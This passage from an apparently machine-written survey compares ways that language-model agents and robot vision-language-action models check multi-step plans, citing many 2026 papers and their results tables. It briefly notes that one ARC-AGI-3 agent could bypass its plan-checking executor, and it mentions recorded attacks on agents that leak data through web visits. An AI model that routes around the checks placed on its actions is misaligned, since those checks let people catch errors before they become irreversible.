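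Huang and colleagues recommend cautious planning when the agent knows little about its surroundings or when failures have serious consequences, and bold planning when it has reliable information and can recover easily. They haven't tested this advice outside text games.

### Learning how far to plan

EOCV sets a maximum of five actions and relies on a rule to stop earlier. In *Act More, Decide Less*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to choose the length of each plan. The models didn't learn this well from ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded them only for finishing the task. One model ended up writing about one action per call. Another wrote five or six and solved fewer tasks than models trained to act one step at a time.

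Their method, SPACE, gives the model examples of where to stop and check its observations. During training, a language model turns successful runs into short programs made of subroutines, such as finding an object or heating it. The end of each subroutine marks where the agent should look again before continuing. The trained agent doesn't need the programs and writes three or four actions per call on average.

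The table shows results on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training method | Tasks solved | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Best one-action method | 83.6% | 18.8 |
| Several actions, ordinary reinforcement learning | 65.6% | 5.5 |
| SPACE | 94.5% | 5.2 |

The last two agents made about the same number of calls, so the large gap in success must come from other differences, such as better-placed stops and the extra training examples. SPACE has no critic and interrupts a plan only when the game rejects an action. Yang and colleagues warn that observing less often may be risky when the surroundings change unpredictably or safety matters.

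### Stopping at the first wrong frame

Predictions can be exact when the environment is simple enough to simulate. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar grid-based games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with a person, and an agent that needs twice as many on a level earns a quarter of the credit. Thinking doesn't affect the score, so the reason to check a plan is to save actions, rather than tokens as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

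*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a Python simulation of each game as it plays. A program called the plan executor runs each planned action in both the simulation and the game. If the predicted frame differs from the real one in any cell, the executor stops the plan, and the agent has to correct its simulation. The agent could bypass the executor by sending moves directly to the game. With GPT-5.5, it finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58% on average.

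Newer models have beaten that result and need less of this structure. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve …?* (Rodionov, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol finished every level of the public games and scored about 99% with a version of the agent that tested its simulation against recorded play. At the highest effort setting, it also finished every level when it only had to keep a written description of the game. The plan executor was still among the agent's files, but no prompt mentioned it, so neither study measures how much it helps to stop a plan when a frame doesn't match the prediction.

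Sarbloh, another ARC-AGI-3 agent, continues with a plan even after a prediction proves wrong. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes how it can send up to 100 moves at once. Its program records the first wrong prediction but stops the plan only for events such as the end of a level or two identical moves in a row that change nothing. An optional rule also stops the plan when the game returns to an earlier position. With that rule on, the share of calls that sent only a single move rose from 9% to 18%, while the number of completed levels rose only from 50 to 52 out of 97. Interrupting plans can therefore make a planner write shorter ones, so that planning ahead saves fewer model calls.

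## SV-VLA: a small, fast check on robot movements

The planners described so far choose actions such as "pick up the apple" and leave the arm's movements to other software. A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces the movements itself. It turns camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current state into actions the robot can execute (*MANGO*, 2026). Each action lasts a fraction of a second and is a short list of numbers, such as how far to move and turn the gripper and whether to close it.

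A large VLA is usually too slow to run before every movement, so it writes a list of movements, called an action chunk, in one call. This is single-pass multi-step planning on a much shorter timescale, since a chunk of 50 movements at ten per second lasts five seconds. The robot normally carries out the chunk open loop, without checking new observations. If the gripper misses the apple at movement 10, the robot still makes the other 40 movements as if it were holding the apple.

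A large vision-language model can't check movements at this speed. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Flash took about five seconds to judge an image, by which time the chunk would be over. *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SV-VLA, which uses a small network instead.

### Why a future movement can't be checked in advance

Language models have a similar speed problem, and one remedy is speculative decoding. A small model drafts several words, and a large model checks them all at once. This works because checking each word requires only the text before it, which the draft already contains.

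Wang and colleagues point out that robot movements are different. Whether the fifth movement still fits depends on what the camera shows after the fourth, and that image doesn't exist until the robot has made the fourth movement. In symbols:

I_{t+1} ~ M(· | I_t, a_t, s_t)

The next image I_{t+1} depends on the current image I_t, the movement a_t, the robot's state s_t and how the environment responds, M. A program can check all 64 movements against the current image at once, but the robot will make most of them in situations that image doesn't show. Checks that use new images have to happen one after another, as the robot moves.

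Prediction partly solves this problem. The method in *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) judges a chunk by predicting what would happen if the robot carried out different lengths of it. *Pre-VLA* (2026) describes a network that scores each chunk before the robot starts it. The network raised average success from 30.8% to 37.6% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. Such methods can reject a poor chunk, but they can't detect an object that slips after the chunk has begun.

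### Comparing two movements

SV-VLA works as follows:

1. The VLA writes a chunk of 64 movements. It also outputs a planning summary, a list of numbers from one of its upper layers that represents the instruction and the scene at that moment.
2. The robot makes the first movement unchecked.
3. Before each later movement, the small network, called the verifier, receives the newest image and the planning summary, and proposes a movement of its own.
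4. If the planned movement is close enough to the verifier's, the robot makes the planned one. Otherwise it discards the rest of the chunk and calls the VLA again.

The gap between the two movements is:

E_t = norm(‖a′_t − a_t‖₁)

Here a_t is the planned movement and a′_t is the verifier's. The double bars mean the sum of the differences between corresponding numbers, and "norm" rescales that sum to between 0 and 1. The robot continues if E_t is at most a threshold τ and replans otherwise. The main experiments used τ = 0.2.

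Because the check uses a single total, it can miss an important difference. Suppose a movement consists of seven numbers between −1 and 1, and the rescaling divides by the largest possible total, which is 14. If the two movements differ only in that one closes the gripper and the other opens it, the gap is 2/14, or about 0.14, and the planned movement passes. Wang and colleagues don't give the exact rescaling, so their program may avoid this.

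The verifier learns from demonstrations to predict the correct movement, but the robot never carries out its predictions. When the researchers instead let the verifier control the robot after a single call to the VLA, success on one group of tasks fell to 15.5%. A network that rarely completes the task itself can therefore still be a useful critic, because its predictions only have to differ from the planned movements when those movements are wrong.

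### The cost of each movement

Let C_VLA be the cost of a call to the large model, C_verify the cost of a check and K the length of a chunk. If every check passes, the cost per movement is:

C_VLA / K + C_verify

If every check fails, the computing time per movement is C_VLA + C_verify. Wang and colleagues describe the best case as taking little more time than an unchecked chunk, but their timings suggest otherwise. A call to the VLA took 1.373 seconds on average and a check took 0.081 seconds. With chunks of 64, planning takes only 0.021 seconds per movement, so a check before each one would raise the total to 0.102 seconds, almost five times as much. The total rises this much because a check is 17 times faster than a VLA call but runs 63 times as often.

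The measured results were better than this because the verifier ran less often.

| Method | Success on LIBERO | VLA calls per run | Verifier calls per run | Model time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks of 8, unchecked | 96.0% | 14.5 | 0 | 15.9 s |
| Chunks of 64, unchecked | 79.5% | 4.2 | 0 | 5.7 s |
| SV-VLA, chunks of up to 64 | 90.9% | 6.7 | 13.3 | 8.8 s |

SV-VLA recovered about two-thirds of the success rate lost by moving from short chunks to long ones, and kept about two-thirds of the time saved. The paper's headline speed-up of 2.17 times over chunks of 8 averages three ratios, one for each group of tasks, while the times in the table give a speed-up of 1.8 times. Speculative decoding, which checks movements against the old image, reached a success rate of 81.7% with a speed-up of 1.36 times.

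The benefit varied between the groups. On LIBERO-Object, SV-VLA raised the success rate of long chunks by 18 points, to 95.3%, and on LIBERO-Spatial by 15 points, to 83.0%. On LIBERO-Goal it raised success only from 93.2% to 94.4%, while the speed-up fell from 2.78 to 1.56.

The 13.3 verifier calls don't fit the published algorithm, which checks every movement except the first in each chunk. With chunks of 8, a run took about 110 movements. If SV-VLA's runs were at least as long, it should have made more than 100 checks. At 0.081 seconds each, these would have taken over eight seconds, leaving less than one of the reported 8.8 seconds for planning. With the planner's time added, SV-VLA would be slower than unchecked chunks of 8. The program may therefore have checked only about two movements per chunk, or the reported count may measure something else. Even without the checks, the timings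 are slightly inconsistent, since 6.7 VLA calls at 1.373 seconds each would take 9.2 seconds, more than the reported total.

### What the newest image adds

An ablation on LIBERO-Spatial removed each of the verifier's inputs in turn.

| Version | Success | Movements between replans |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks of 8, unchecked | 93.0% | 8 |
| Chunks of 64, unchecked | 68.0% | 64 |
| SV-VLA | 83.0% | 37.2 |
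| SV-VLA without the planning summary | 73.7% | 24.9 |
| SV-VLA without the current image | 63.7% | 13.1 |

Checking raised success by 15 points when the check used the current image. When the image was removed, the robot did no better than with no check, even though it replanned almost three times as often as the complete system. This is direct evidence that the check needs a current observation.

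The size of the gap is harder to interpret. In the formulas as printed, the verifier doesn't receive the current step number. Without the image, its only input is the planning summary, which stays the same throughout the chunk, so it would propose the same movement at every step. The robot would then replan whenever the plan called for a different movement. A verifier that received the old image and the step number would be a fairer comparison.

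It is also odd that replanning every 13 movements gave a lower success rate than never interrupting a chunk of 64. Other experiments confirm that replanning more often isn't always better. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a different VLA succeeded in 93.0% of LIBERO tasks when it replanned every two movements and 94.9% when it replanned every six. Using the model's internal signals to decide when to replan gave 97.3%. *Continue or Replan?* (2026) reports that replanning every 20 movements did no better than carrying out the whole chunk on 50 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots.

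*PACT-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the value of fresh observations more cleanly. The robot plans its next chunk while still carrying out the current one, so the new chunk is slightly out of date when it begins. The VLA generates four candidate chunks, and a scoring rule selects the one that best fits an image taken just before the switch. For comparison, the researchers kept the model, number of candidates and scoring rule the same, but scored the chunks against the older image that the model had used for planning.

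In 150 trials, a real robot made toast, loaded a dishwasher and poured coffee beans. It succeeded 82.0% of the time when selection used the newer image, 64.7% when selection used the older one, and 60.0% when it used the first candidate without selection. If the choice of image made no difference, a gap of 17 points or more between the two images would occur less than 1% of the time. In LIBERO, when the delay was too short for a newer image to be available, selection slightly lowered average success for both models tested. Selection without a newer image therefore helped little or not at all.

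### SAVE-WAM: checking the next segment during the current one

In SV-VLA's algorithm, the robot waits for every check and every new chunk. SAVE-WAM (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does most of the checking and chunk generation while the robot is moving. It is designed for world-action models, which predict future camera images as well as movements.

The model writes a long chunk, which the program divides into segments. While the robot carries out one segment, the program takes a new image and checks the next segment against it. If the segment passes, the robot continues without stopping. If not, the program discards the rest of the chunk and the model plans again.

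Suppose each segment has eight movements and the robot has just reached movement 16. It is committed to movements 16 to 23, so the program uses the current image to check movements 24 to 31. That image will be eight movements old when the checked segment begins. If someone moves the cup in the meantime, this check can't detect it, but the image is still much newer than the one the model used to write the chunk.

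The most direct check would have the model generate the segment again from the new image and compare the two versions. SAVE-WAM runs only one step of that generation process. The model normally produces movements by starting with random numbers and removing the noise over several steps. For the check, the program adds noise to the planned movements, shows the model the new image, and has it perform a single step. The planned movements still fit if the model's correction points back towards them, and are probably outdated if it points elsewhere.

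This one-step score agreed well with the full comparison on two tasks. Given one segment that the full comparison would accept and one it would reject, the score ranked them correctly about 90% of the time.

| Version | Hanging a mug: success | Time | Placing a can in a basket: success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks of 64, unchecked | 4% | 121 s | 76% | 105 s |
| Full comparison before each segment | 40% | 184 s | 86% | 159 s |
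| One-step check before each segment | 38% | 162 s | 84% | 131 s |
| One-step check during the previous segment | 38% | 139 s | 82% | 124 s |

The three kinds of check differed in success by only one or two trials out of 50, while the time fell at each stage.

Almost all the remaining delay comes from rejections. When a check fails, the robot has no approved movements left and has to wait for a new chunk. On average, the model worked for 31.0 seconds per task, and the robot spent 8.1 of those seconds waiting. Of the checks themselves, 99.9% held up the robot for at most a millisecond, but this was an easy test because the simulator took nearly six seconds to run each segment, which left plenty of time for a check.

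Rejections became more common further into a chunk. The program rejected 8% of the segments it checked in the first quarter, 39% in the middle half and 77% in the last quarter. The 77% figure covers only chunks that had passed every earlier check, which means few chunks of 64 reached the end.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on 50 RoboTwin tasks, with 50 trials of each in standard scenes and 50 in randomized ones.

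| Method | Success, standard | Success, randomized | Model time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks of 16, robot waits for each plan | 92.8% | 90.7% | 55.0 s | 98.0 s |
| Chunks of 32, planned during movement, unchecked | 85.6% | 83.7% | 31.0 s | 80.3 s |
| Chunks of 64, planned during movement, unchecked | 82.8% | 83.2% | 15.8 s | 76.7 s |
| SAVE-WAM, chunks of up to 64 | 92.8% | 89.2% | 31.0 s | 91.4 s |

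In standard scenes, SAVE-WAM averaged 31.6 movements per chunk, almost the same as the unchecked version with chunks of 32, and the two used the same model time. The seven-point gap between them therefore comes mainly from when the robot replanned and what it had checked, rather than how often it replanned. SAVE-WAM matched the robot that waits for each plan but finished only 7% sooner, partly because the simulator took up most of the time.

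The speed-up was larger on a real robot arm. In one task the robot had to put a cube on a plate, and in the other it had to pick up a cube that the researchers moved after the robot had started. The researchers ran each method ten times on each task.

| Method | Cube to plate | Moved cube |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks of 16, robot waits for each plan | 9 of 10, 44.1 s | 7 of 10, 50.6 s |
| Chunks of 32, unchecked | 4 of 10, 23.9 s | 1 of 10, 32.8 s |
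| Chunks of 32 with SAVE-WAM | 9 of 10, 28.5 s | 7 of 10, 33.4 s |

SAVE-WAM was about 1.5 times as fast as waiting for each plan, with the same number of successes. Some of the time saved came from running the arm at a higher rate, which longer chunks make possible. Moving the cube also changed the real scene during a plan, which did not happen in CLEA's kitchen trials.

### CheckVLA: predicting what the camera should show

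SV-VLA and SAVE-WAM both check whether a model would still choose similar movements. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether the movements are having the expected effect. This resembles EOCV, except that the predictions come from a separate world model rather than the planner. The world model is a network trained to predict how the camera's view will change. It receives the latest image and the planned movements and predicts the next few observations as lists of numbers.

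A single mismatch is weak evidence because an arm briefly blocking the camera can cause one. A second small network therefore examines up to 32 recent comparisons and produces a risk score. When the score crosses a threshold, the VLA replaces the rest of the chunk. The researchers set the threshold using successful runs, aiming for false alarms in no more than 5% of them.

CheckVLA reports both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate from the same simulated tasks, which most of the earlier systems lack. The researchers disturbed 1,080 runs in RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen, for example by pushing or moving an object. CheckVLA raised the alarm in time for a repair in 77.9% of the disturbed runs that would otherwise have failed. It gave a false alarm in 4.8% of undisturbed successful runs. It also detected 70.4% of 186 naturally occurring failures in time.

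The world model needs the movements as input because a moving robot changes most of what its camera shows. Timely detection fell to 48.6% when the researchers trained a version on images alone, and to 37.9% when they paired the images with the wrong movements during training.

Success on the disturbed runs rose from 28.6% without checks to 47.6% with CheckVLA, but detecting a problem doesn't guarantee a repair. In a sample of 140 remaining failures, 31% involved a late or missed alarm, 24% had become physically impossible to repair, and 14% happened because the VLA couldn't produce suitable movements even after a correct alarm.

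In the main test, on 50 undisturbed tasks, CheckVLA succeeded in 36.1% of runs, compared with 27.6% for replanning on a fixed schedule with almost the same number of VLA calls. Only 3.9 points of that 8.5-point difference came from replanning when the alarm sounded instead of on schedule. The rest came from a better way of rewriting the chunk and from added memory.

Even the 3.9-point gain is uncertain, because the paper's figures conflict. CheckVLA made 2.4 more VLA calls per run than the version that never interrupted a chunk, but an appendix counts only 0.06 replacement chunks per run on the same set of tasks. So few replacements can't explain the extra calls or much of the gain. The figures are more consistent in a separate test on 606 undisturbed runs, where CheckVLA succeeded in 68.9%, compared with 64.8% for scheduled replanning. CheckVLA also made about a fifth as many replacements,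 but the four-point difference in success could be due to chance.

The check took at most 16 milliseconds in 95% of cases. Writing a replacement chunk took about 0.3 seconds, or three movements, during which the robot continued with the old one. When the researchers varied this delay on the disturbed runs, 55.8% succeeded with no delay and 31.4% with a delay of ten movements. That was lower than the 34.0% that succeeded when the robot ignored the alarm and finished its chunk before replanning. Even a fast critic can therefore reduce the success rate if the planner takes too long to respond.

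## Tool-using agents: checking before an action that cannot be undone

A robot arm keeps moving while its planner writes a replacement chunk, but a software agent that books flights or refunds orders can usually wait, because nothing happens until it calls the next tool. Looking up an order also carries little risk because it doesn't change the order. The agent can therefore skip the check on calls that only read information and use a slow, careful critic for calls that change something.

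*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecAgent, a system built on this division. A small language model carries out most of the task, and a large one serves as the critic.

### Holding the first change

SpecAgent works as follows:

1. The small model calls tools one at a time. The program immediately runs any call that only reads information, and the model sees the result before choosing its next call.
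2. When the model proposes a call that would change something, such as cancelling an order, the program holds it.
3. The large model reads the history and the new steps. It returns the number of steps it accepts, counting from the start, and a reason for rejecting the next one. If it can, it also supplies a replacement.
4. If the large model accepts every step, the program carries out the held call. Otherwise, it deletes the first bad step and everything after it, then carries out the replacement. If there is no valid replacement, the large model takes another turn to write one.
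5. The small model continues from there.

SpecAgent's lookups have already returned their results when the review begins, so the agent never has to guess them, as it would in single-pass planning. This also lets one review cover several steps. SV-VLA could not check its fifth movement in advance because the camera image after the fourth didn't exist yet.

If the small model makes six lookups in a row (eight on one benchmark), the program adds them to the permanent history without review. The critic reads that history later and can still stop a bad refund, but it can no longer remove the wrong lookup that led to it.

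### A refund that became an exchange

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a customer wants a refund. The small model finds the customer's account, retrieves the order, checks the returns policy and then proposes to exchange the item. The program has run the three lookups but holds the exchange. The large model accepts the lookups and rejects the exchange, because the customer asked for a refund and the order is within the 30-day limit. It supplies the correct refund call, and the small model then writes the reply.

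In this example, the bad step came last. If the small model had instead mistyped the order number in step 2 and retrieved someone else's order, it would have checked that order against the policy in step 3 and proposed to refund it in step 4. Both steps might look correct for the retrieved order, but it is the wrong order, so the critic would keep only step 1. Some of the discarded work may have been sound, such as reading the general returns policy, but repeating a lookup takes little time.

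The critic is prompted to accept any justified step, even if the large model would have chosen a different one. When Wang and colleagues required each step to match the large model's exactly, the critic rejected valid steps, and success on retail tasks fell from 87.7% to 82.5%, not far above the 80.4% the small model achieved alone.

The only check on the critic's replacement call is that it is in the right format and runs. If the critic rejected a correct refund and substituted an exchange, the program would carry out the exchange. LLM-Cave's critic, which could override the planner, had the same weakness.

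### Success and cost

In the main tests, the small model was Qwen3.5-4B and the large one was Qwen3.5-397B. τ²-Bench simulates customers dealing with an agent that must follow a written company policy. AutomationBench contains long business workflows, and the VitaBench tasks used here involve food delivery.

| Benchmark | Small model alone | SpecAgent | Large model alone | Large-model calls per task, alone → SpecAgent | Time per task, alone → SpecAgent |
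|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 13.8 → 3.1 | 305 s → 126 s |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 80.4% | 87.7% | 88.6% | 13.1 → 3.1 | 162 s → 88 s |
| AutomationBench | 6.8% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 17.4 → 11.8 | 307 s → 175 s |
| VitaBench | 34.0% | 44.5% | 48.0% | 21.9 → 8.2 | 197 s → 135 s |

On the airline tasks, the 95% confidence interval for SpecAgent's difference from the large model runs from 5.3 points worse to 5.3 points better. That range is wider than the six-point gap between the two models, so the apparent tie is imprecise.

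SpecAgent takes less time because it replaces most of the large model's writing with reading, and a language model can read many words at once but has to write them one after another. Total computation rises by 30% to 87% because each review requires rereading the history.

The saving also depends on the quality of the drafts. If the critic accepts each step with probability p, independently, then one review of n steps yields on average this many usable steps, counting the repair:

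(1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

For six steps, this is 4.7 at p = 0.9 but 2.0 at p = 0.5. On AutomationBench, which is closer to p = 0.5, the large model had to write a separate repair after about three-quarters of its reviews, and SpecAgent recovered less than half of the gap between the models.

In another test, the small model ran on a local computer and called one of three large models over the internet. SpecAgent recovered 53% to 75% of the gap and cut the cost of using the large model by 19% to 41%. It saved little or no time because the local model was about as slow as the remote ones.

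### How often the reviewer is wrong

Wang and colleagues don't report how often the critic wrongly accepted or rejected a sequence. On VitaBench, it rejected about 77% of the sequences it reviewed, although the small model could solve 34% of the tasks alone. Either the rejections were concentrated in tasks the small model couldn't solve, or the critic also stopped acceptable work. When the critic also checked replies to customers or sequences of lookups, success on the retail tasks fell and the number of large-model calls more than tripled.

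In *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026), OpenAI's o3-mini reviewed GPT-4o's tool calls before they ran. On single requests from BFCL, a standard test of tool calling, o3-mini corrected 36.8% of the wrong responses and made 11.7% of the right ones wrong.

Ta and colleagues describe this as a benefit-to-risk ratio of 3:1, but there are far more right responses to spoil than wrong ones to fix. GPT-4o was right about 91% of the time on the main group of tasks, so out of 1,000 responses, a reviewer with these error rates would fix 33 and spoil 106. It would help only if the agent were right less than 76% of the time. The paper's figures conflict, because the reported accuracy rose slightly, to 91.8%, when these error rates would have lowered it.

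In one example from the same study, an airline's policy required the agent to check seat availability before booking, but the agent tried to book immediately, and the reviewer stopped the call. On τ²-Bench, with GPT-4o as the reviewer, average success rose from 48.7% to 55.8%. All of the gain came from telecom tasks, while airline and retail scores fell slightly.

A designer could instead find out which calls benefit from review. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each proposed tool call either to go to a reviewer or to run directly. Because the assignment was random, the difference in final success between reviewed and unreviewed calls of the same kind measures the effect of review. Review helped with several kinds of order handling in a retail test. In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with tools such as messaging and contacts, the effect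 varied with the task and the agent. Sawarni and colleagues conclude that review can harm performance as well as improve it.

### Which actions are irreversible?

SpecAgent divides calls into reads and changes, but some changes are easier to reverse than others. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of action: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for, and those that are permanent. It argues that better tools, but not a better planner, can make a completed action easier to reverse, for example by offering a way to cancel.

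Even an exact inverse can fail if something else has changed since the original action. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests (*Can You Undo It?*, 2026), restoring a saved copy of a file undid the agent's edit but also erased work that someone had added later. They also sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility and found the sorting difficult. When one of them reviewed 148 of the draft labels with an AI assistant, only 75 of the ratings matched.

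Reading can also do harm, since requesting a web page can send private data to the page's owner. Waghmare and Sufi applied two approval rules to 29 recorded attacks on agents. A rule that required approval before every change covered the harmful call in 18 of them. Their own rule covered all 29, and the whole improvement came from treating web visits as possible leaks. It required only nine more approvals than the first rule over 1,209 harmless runs.

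In the τ²-Bench and VitaBench tests, SpecAgent sent replies to customers without review, although an agent can't take back a false promise of a refund.

### Testing the rest of the plan

SpecAgent's critic is entirely a language model. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) instead use an ordinary program for as much of the checking as possible. Their system, CGAP, converts a catalogue of tools into PDDL, the planning language used in the Blocksworld experiments. A tool's required inputs become its preconditions, and its outputs become its effects. A language model identifies what the user wants, and a conventional planner searches for the shortest sequence of tools that achieves it.

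Suppose the user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The planner can't predict what the tools will return, so it tracks only whether some coordinates are available, not which city they belong to. Its plan has one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts.

After the Paris forecast, a language model proposes an extra lookup for Nice, and later one for Tuesday's date. The program inserts each lookup only if the whole remaining plan would be valid from the current state. It inserts both, so the five planned actions become seven calls.

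Before each call, the program checks the tool's preconditions and the format of its inputs. Each input must also come from a cited source, such as the user's message or an earlier result. After each call, the program updates its facts and tests the remaining plan again. This is plan monitoring, as in PLANEX1, except that most of the preconditions come from the tool catalogue instead of being written by hand.

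For example, sending a text message requires cellular service, which the phone can't turn on in low-battery mode. If the agent tries to send a message and finds that the service is off, the rest of the plan no longer passes the critic's check. The planner then searches for a new plan that turns off low-battery mode and turns on the service before trying again.

The table compares CGAP with an ordinary agent that calls tools in a loop. ToolSandbox scores measure how closely a run matches a list of milestones, while the other scores are success rates.

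| Language model | ToolSandbox | ComplexFuncBench (travel services) | BFCL, longer conversations | τ²-Bench, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 52.3 → 81.2 | 47.6% → 58.0% | 34.0% → 52.0% | 47.4% → 61.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6 → 83.1 | 53.2% → 64.0% | 48.0% → 62.0% | 33.3% → 44.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.4 → 86.3 | 60.8% → 66.0% | 56.5% → 62.5% | 64.9% → 73.7% |

With gpt-oss-20b, CGAP used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent on the first three benchmarks. An ordinary agent that spent about as many tokens on checking its own work gained only three to five points on those benchmarks, so extra computation explains little of CGAP's improvement.

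No ablation removes the test of the remaining plan, so its contribution is less clear. The model includes actions that make an earlier fact false only in ToolSandbox. On the other three benchmarks, a successful call can't invalidate the rest of the plan, so the test has few problems to detect. The ordinary agent with gpt-oss-20b scored 62.8 on ToolSandbox tasks that depend on the phone's settings. Adding the rules about settings to its prompt raised this to 79.6, and CGAP scored 98.4. A planner that ignored how one action can undo another scored 8.9 points lower than CGAP.

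Exact planning also matters less with a stronger model. Replacing the search with a plan written by the language model lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by 4 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. GPT-5 mini lost at most 5 points, and only the ToolSandbox difference was clearly more than chance.

### What CGAP leaves to a language model

The program can confirm that an order number came from a real source, but not that it belongs to the order the customer meant. Suppose a customer has two orders and wants to cancel one. Both numbers appear in earlier results, so either would pass the checks. A language-model verifier compares the call with the request only after the tool has run, so it can prevent CGAP from reporting the wrong cancellation as a success but can't undo the cancellation.

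Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how often the verifier errs. Removing the verifier lowered scores by 1.6 to 2.7 points with gpt-oss-20b, and only the ToolSandbox difference was clearly more than chance. In SpecAgent, a critic makes this judgement before the call and is prompted to reject a change with the wrong order or payment number, even if the agent could reverse it later. Before any change, a system could have CGAP's program check the preconditions and a language model check the target.

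### How far a plan runs before it fails

A success rate can hide failed calls, because an agent may try something impossible, receive an error and recover. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, instead measure how far an agent gets before its first invalid call. A prefix is the first k calls of a run, and it is executable if every one of them works in the state left by the calls before it. If FED (first-error depth) is the position of the first invalid call, the share of runs that are still clean after k calls is:

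PEC(k) = P(FED > k)

The researchers compared a step-by-step agent with one that had to follow a plan written in advance. In a third version, a language model checked the plan before the agent made any call, and the planner could revise it until it had written five versions. The checklist had five points:

- **Tools and inputs.** Every tool exists, and its inputs have the right names and types.
- **Dependencies.** Every value comes from the user, the starting state or an earlier step.
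- **Information.** The plan looks up or asks for what it needs before using it.
- **Preconditions.** Required steps, such as authorization, come first.
- **State.** Each change is possible given the changes before it.

The table shows results for GPT-4.1 on 200 longer BFCL conversations.

| Agent | Clean after 1 call | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Whole run clean | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
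| Step by step | 93% | 84% | 74% | 61% | 62% | 52% |
| Unchecked plan | 65% | 48% | 39% | 33% | 35% | 93% |
| Checked plan | 99% | 97% | 95% | 82% | 96% | 96% |

The figure for the whole run can be higher than the figure after four calls because runs that end before the fourth call don't count as clean after four.

The unchecked plans achieved nearly the same task success as the checked ones, but 130 of the 200 unchecked runs included an invalid call, compared with seven after checking. More than a third of the unchecked runs failed on the very first call. Nothing had happened yet to make that call outdated, so the check was catching plans that were wrong from the start. Checking had a similar effect with two other models and on ToolSandbox. Rezaeian and colleagues don't report which of the five points caught the most errors, and the extra rounds of planning may account for some of the gain.

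Checking the plan in advance had no clear benefit on 164 airline and retail tasks from a later version of τ²-Bench. With GPT-5.4, 93% of runs were clean with or without the check, so there was little for it to catch. In a separate comparison, up to five rounds of checking changed the share of clean runs by less than one percentage point and added almost three minutes per task. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that the customer's answers may make an advance plan outdated, which no check before the first call can detect.

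### From databases to kitchens

Robots have at least as much reason as tool-using agents to check most carefully before an irreversible action, such as cutting or pouring. The reason for dropping later steps also applies, because if a robot has picked up salt instead of sugar, its plan to add it to the cake mix is wrong too.

SpecAgent can delete a wrong lookup from its history, but deleting a step doesn't reverse its physical effects. In an example from *Recova* (2026), a robot that has knocked over a cup must set it upright before it can continue pouring. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a test of how robots recover from failures, also requires the robot to restore the scene with new actions before returning to its goal. Checking the scene can also change it, since a robot may have to open a fridge to see inside, and the fridge must then be closed.

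Checks on the format of a tool call transfer directly to robots, because a robot's skills are often functions with fixed inputs, as CLEA's were. Precondition checks are harder to transfer, because a robot has to judge from an image whether a fridge is open, while a tool-using agent can look up in a database whether an order is still pending. Rezaeian and colleagues say their method also assumes explicit rules and a state the program can read.

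The high success rates after invalid calls also depend on the agents working with software. A tool that receives an impossible request typically returns an error and changes nothing, so the agent can try again. With Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest of the three models tested, 138 of the 148 successful BFCL runs with unchecked plans had included an invalid call. A robot gripper that reaches for a handle in the wrong place, however, may push the pan off the stove.

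Holding an action for review is safe only if the delay does no harm. An order may change during the review, but the cancellation tool can check its status again and reject the cancellation if needed. Milk on a hot stove keeps heating during the review, so the robot may need to turn the heat down before the review starts.
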